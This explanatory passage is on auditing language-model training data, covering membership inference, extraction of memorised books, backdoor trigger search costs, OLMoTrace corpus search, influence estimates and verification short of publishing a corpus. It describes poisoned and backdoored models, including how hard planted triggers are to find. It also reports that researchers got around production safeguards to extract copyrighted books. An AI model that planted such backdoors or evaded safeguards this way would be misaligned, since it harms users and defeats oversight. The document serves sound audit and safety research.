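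Researchers keep proposing new scores, such as the one in *Gap-K%* (2026), but a better score would not solve the problem that *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) presents as fundamental. To convince a court, an author has to show that the method would rarely accuse a developer wrongly. Measuring that requires otherwise identical models trained without the author's text, and nobody outside the company can train those.

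They do describe a sound method for authors who plan ahead. A newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it. Later it would ask how probable the model finds the real number compared with the alternatives. If the model never saw the article, the real number is equally likely to have any rank, so:

chance of a false accusation ≤ k / N

N is the number of possible identifiers and k is the lowest rank the newspaper would accept as proof. With a billion identifiers, a rank in the top 1,000 would occur by chance at most once in a million times. The method does not work for text that is already online without an identifier.

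### Recovering memorised text

Extraction is stronger evidence. The auditor gets the model to write out a passage too long to produce by chance. In the usual test, the auditor gives the model 50 tokens (about 37 words) of a document and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50.

Shorter matches can overstate how much a model has memorised. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it reproduced the next ten tokens. It did so for 7.54% of passages in its training data and about 1.8% of comparable passages written afterwards. It could not have memorised the newer passages, so about 24% of its apparent successes on the training passages were probably luck.

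They propose turning this comparison into a formal test. The auditor scores a suspected passage by the probability that the model would write it, does the same for N comparable passages that the model cannot have seen, and computes:

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If the suspected passage ranks ahead of all 999 unseen passages, the p-value is 0.001. The test's reliability depends on the comparison passages, and it is easiest to run on a model like OLMo 2, because auditors can check which passages are in its corpus.

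Auditors can also use probabilities to find memorised text that a model would almost never write. For books and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the researchers found that even a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token passage was too high to be luck. Nobody could find such passages by collecting the model's answers, so auditors with access to probabilities can detect much more memorised text than auditors without that access.

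Companies' safeguards do not reliably prevent extraction. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards for Claude and GPT-4.1 but not for Gemini or Grok. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. Newer models have since replaced all four.

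Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text it memorised earlier. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, another 2026 paper, reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects that figure because it counts matches as short as five words and pools them from about 100 times as much generated text as the book contains. The prompts also included detailed summaries, which could have given away some of the wording. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of hundreds of words, are real, and that fine-tuning can expose memorised text. Earlier researchers had used fine-tuning to recover parts of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT.

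Extraction mainly recovers text that is repeated in the corpus. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested two models whose training data is public. The models continued passages correctly about 0.9% of the time if the passage occurred once in the corpus, and 45% to 49% of the time if it occurred at least ten times, though the second group had only 26 passages. Failing to extract a passage is therefore weak evidence that it wasn't in the corpus. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

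For the payments company, extraction might show that the model memorised a widely copied file containing outdated encryption, but not how many other files used the same method. An auditor also cannot rely on membership inference to predict extraction results, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two.

### How many triggers a tester would have to try

Most audits test behaviour instead of looking for particular texts. This works well for a flaw that appears under ordinary conditions. If a fraction q of relevant requests produces the flaw, the chance of missing it in n independent tests is:

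(1 − q)ⁿ

For a flaw that affects one request in 1,000, the chance of missing it is 37% after 1,000 tests and 5% after 3,000. The payments company could run that many requests through a code scanner in an afternoon.

A backdoor is much harder to find, because q is close to zero unless the prompt contains the trigger. Suppose the trigger is an arbitrary sequence from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and the tester can run 1,000 prompts a second.

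| Length of the trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try each one once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 100,000 | Under two minutes |
| 2 tokens | 10 billion | About four months |
| 3 tokens | 10¹⁵ | About 32,000 years |
| 4 tokens | 10²⁰ | About 3 billion years |

Packing 1,000 candidates into each prompt would divide these times by 1,000, if the trigger still worked when surrounded by so much meaningless text. Searching for a four-token trigger would still take about 3 million years. Trying the right trigger once may not be enough, since the rare string that Hu and colleagues planted worked on the largest model in only 1.8% of single attempts.

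The table assumes a blind search, but testers can search more efficiently. If the trigger is a company's name, they could work through a list of companies. With CodeScan, the scanner for poisoned code models, testers don't need to know the trigger, but they must specify which flaw to look for.

The third premise is therefore true of backdoors that nobody suspects. It is mostly false for the outdated encryption, which needs no trigger and which a scanner can recognise. Behaviours that appear only in unusual situations fall between these two cases, since ordinary tests may or may not include those situations.

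### Searching trillions of words

If the payments company had the corpus, it could search for the outdated method. Elazar and colleagues built their search tool on an index that lists every document containing each word, like the index of a book. Users can combine terms to find, for example, files that mention both an encryption library and an insecure setting. For counts too large for a computer's memory, such as the frequency of every ten-word phrase, they replace each phrase with a short code. Two phrases occasionally get the same code, so the counts are slightly inaccurate.

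A second kind of index, the suffix array, is better for exact phrases. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so software can find them by repeatedly halving the list. For 4.6 trillion tokens, this takes about 42 steps.

The Allen Institute for AI uses such an index in OLMoTrace, a public tool that matches a model's answers to its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works:

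1. Find every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and could not be any longer.
2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, usually long ones with rare words. The number kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge stretches that overlap and excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many words they share with the question and answer, giving rare words more weight.

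For OLMo 2, the tool covers 3.2 billion documents from all stages of training. The first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average for an answer of about 458 tokens. The matches are often only loosely relevant. A language model scored the top document's relevance at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

Exact matching can miss code that a model has copied, because each variable the model renames breaks the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but often missed the true source of renamed snippets longer than 15 tokens. The payments company's tool uses the company's own variable names, so the company would do better to search for the name of the encryption setting than for a whole suggestion.

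### Tracing a false date

*Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) gives an example of what such a search can explain. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff in a reply to a user, but its pretraining data ended in December 2022. Someone with only the model might have suspected that the developers had used newer web pages without disclosing it, or that the model had hallucinated the date.

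OLMoTrace found the same wording in examples from the model's post-training data. The developers concluded that the model might have learned the date from those examples, and removed material about such cutoff dates from the post-training data of the 32-billion-parameter version.

The match proves that the false statement was in the training data and shows at which stage. It also makes the theory about secret web pages unnecessary. It does not prove that those examples caused the answer, because the model could have learned the date from differently worded text that an exact search would miss. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matched documents as causes. A proper test would repeat the post-training without the examples and ask the question again. Comparing the smaller model with the larger one is not such a test, because they differ in more than those examples.

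The likely source was in the post-training data, so an outsider with only the pretraining corpus would have missed it. For some problems, then, the fourth premise is true only if the developer releases the data from every training stage.

A developer's stated cutoff date can also mislead when a model repeats it accurately. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) describes how outside researchers used OLMo to show that a model's stated cutoff often doesn't match what it knows.

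People can easily read too much into a search match, since a model that has seen an answer may still calculate it. Another match involves a sum that Anthropic had studied. It found that a Claude model uses a complex internal process to add 36 and 59. The Allen Institute for AI then found the same sum and its answer several times in its own training data. GeekWire reported this as a sign that models may repeat such answers instead of working them out, but the two findings concern different models.

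### Estimating which documents mattered

Influence estimates address cause more directly. They ask how a prediction would change if the developer removed one document and trained the model again. Retraining once per document is impossible, so researchers approximate the answer:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

z is a training document and z′ is the output to explain. ∇L(z) lists how the loss on the document changes as each weight changes, and ∇L(z′) does the same for the output. The result is positive if training on the document pushes the weights in a direction that also makes the output more likely. H, the Hessian, describes how the overall training loss curves as the weights change, and including it corrects for how easily the weights could move in that direction.

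For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 quintillion entries, so every practical method simplifies it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compressed the list for each document to about 65,000 numbers. They could then compare all 365 million passages in C4 with thousands of factual statements, though the index took up 87 terabytes.

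For 84.5% of the facts, the top ten results of an ordinary keyword search included a passage that stated the fact, compared with 51.5% for the influence method. But training the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage raised the probability of the right answer over 2.5 times as much when the influence method had chosen the passage. The passages that most affect whether a model gets a fact right often don't state it. They might mention only a person's name, or make a common answer, such as "English", more likely in general.

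Taking one extra step at the end of training differs from removing a passage from the start. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) therefore trained small models with and without particular kinds of sentence, and checked whether three influence methods could find the sentences responsible. Up to 86% of the top ten results were sentences of the right kind for one grammatical pattern, but the best figure for facts was 35%.

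Checks like this take a lot of computing even for small models. The retraining for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a similar study of grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) considers the calculation infeasible for its model. It instead retrieves training passages similar to an output, and does not present them as causes of it.

### Three objections to relying on the corpus

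Critics can reasonably object that a corpus is too large to read. One person reading 250 words a minute without breaks would need over 30,000 years to finish Olmo 3's pretraining data. An attacker who used 250 documents could hide them among 9.7 billion.

But auditors don't have to read everything. They can search for an encryption setting in seconds, and a language model found the Slovak content farm in FineWeb2 without knowing what to look for. These methods work when the auditor can describe the problem or when the problem leaves a pattern, such as thousands of similar pages. They may well miss 250 documents in ordinary prose, or traits that pass between models through lists of numbers. The objection therefore shows that releasing a corpus doesn't guarantee anyone will find its problems, but outsiders still need the data to find many of them.

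Another objection is that a corpus's contents are a poor guide to a model's behaviour. Schuster and colleagues planted similar insecure files in the training data of two code completers, but only one made ECB, an insecure encryption mode, its top suggestion. Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences from a model's training data that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one. The model's accuracy on such facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Someone who read the corpus to predict which facts the model would get right would have made many mistakes.

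This is a good reason not to condemn a model for what is in its data. It matters less to an auditor who starts from a behaviour, as with the false date, and uses the corpus to choose which explanations to test. Some predictions from the corpus are also fairly good. The number of copies of a passage strongly affects whether a model can recite it, and a model cannot have memorised reports of an event that is missing from all its training data.

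The strongest case against relying on the corpus is that people are harmed by a model's outputs. Insecure code does damage only if the model suggests it, whether or not the corpus contained any. Output tests also cover everything that happened after pretraining, which a search of the pretraining data does not.

This objection is largely right for the outdated encryption, because a code scanner would also show whether a fix had worked. But some harmful outputs look harmless. A high benchmark score looks good unless someone finds the test questions in the training data, as outsiders did with half of ZebraLogic's test set in the data for Olmo 3. A fluent paragraph may be a copy of somebody's article. Backdoors are difficult for another reason, which is that testers can't judge an output they never get the model to produce.

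### Inspection without publication

A developer that won't publish its corpus could still let others check it in more limited ways.

| Method | Who could use it | What it would reveal | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for vetted auditors | A few approved researchers or officials | Anything they have the time and tools to look for | Rare |
| Search without download | Anyone, or registered users | Whether and how often a given text occurs | Public tools exist for open corpora |
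| Audit trail | Internal reviewers, regulators and business customers | Where the data came from, how the developer processed it and who approved it | A proposal with working software |
| Cryptographic proof | Anyone with the proof, though a full audit also needs the data | That a model came from a particular body of data | No known case for a leading model |

Vetted auditors with access to the corpus and enough computing power could do almost everything described above, including searching for planted text. IBM has given a third party access to a corpus, but none of the 41 releases that Ul Islam and Zaman assessed earned credit for doing so. A developer that picks its own auditors may pick undemanding ones.

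A search service would let people ask their own questions about the corpus. Liu and colleagues note that any company with access to a model's full training data could run OLMoTrace on it, and the core software is free. The Allen Institute for AI offers it for models with downloadable training data, so it doesn't need to hide the rest of a matching document. A company with a secret corpus could return only the number of matches. The payments company could then learn how many files use the outdated setting, but not whether those files recommend it or warn against it. The company running the search would also have to limit searches, since a patient user could reconstruct a document by guessing one word at a time and checking the count.

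An audit trail records decisions as people make them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a dated log that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. For pretraining, the log would list each data source and its licence, the rules for filtering and removing duplicates, the dataset version used, and any exceptions that managers approved. It would continue through fine-tuning and use, so a bank whose chatbot gave bad mortgage advice could find out which version had been running and who had authorised it.

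The researchers have released software for keeping such a log. The log would give the payments company a better account of its supplier's filters than most technical reports do, but not the text itself. The company also could not use the log to verify that the first entries were true, and a developer could leave out a source without the log looking incomplete.

Auditors who receive a corpus face the same difficulty, because the developer might show them a cleaner version than the one it used. To allow a cryptographic check, the developer can publish a hash of the corpus before training, which would expose any later change to the text. The developer then has to prove that training on this exact corpus produced the released weights. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof can do this without revealing the text, but producing one takes far more computation than the training itself.

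A less compute-intensive check would require the developer to save the model at many points during training. An auditor could pick two neighbouring versions, repeat the training between them with the disclosed data, and see whether the result nearly matched the later version. This would catch a large substitution in the repeated stretches, but it could easily miss a few hundred documents elsewhere. Statistical tests can also help. Kuditipudi and colleagues used one to find that a Pythia model's documentation named the wrong version of its dataset. Even a perfect proof would show only which data the developer used, so somebody would still have to search the data for the outdated encryption.
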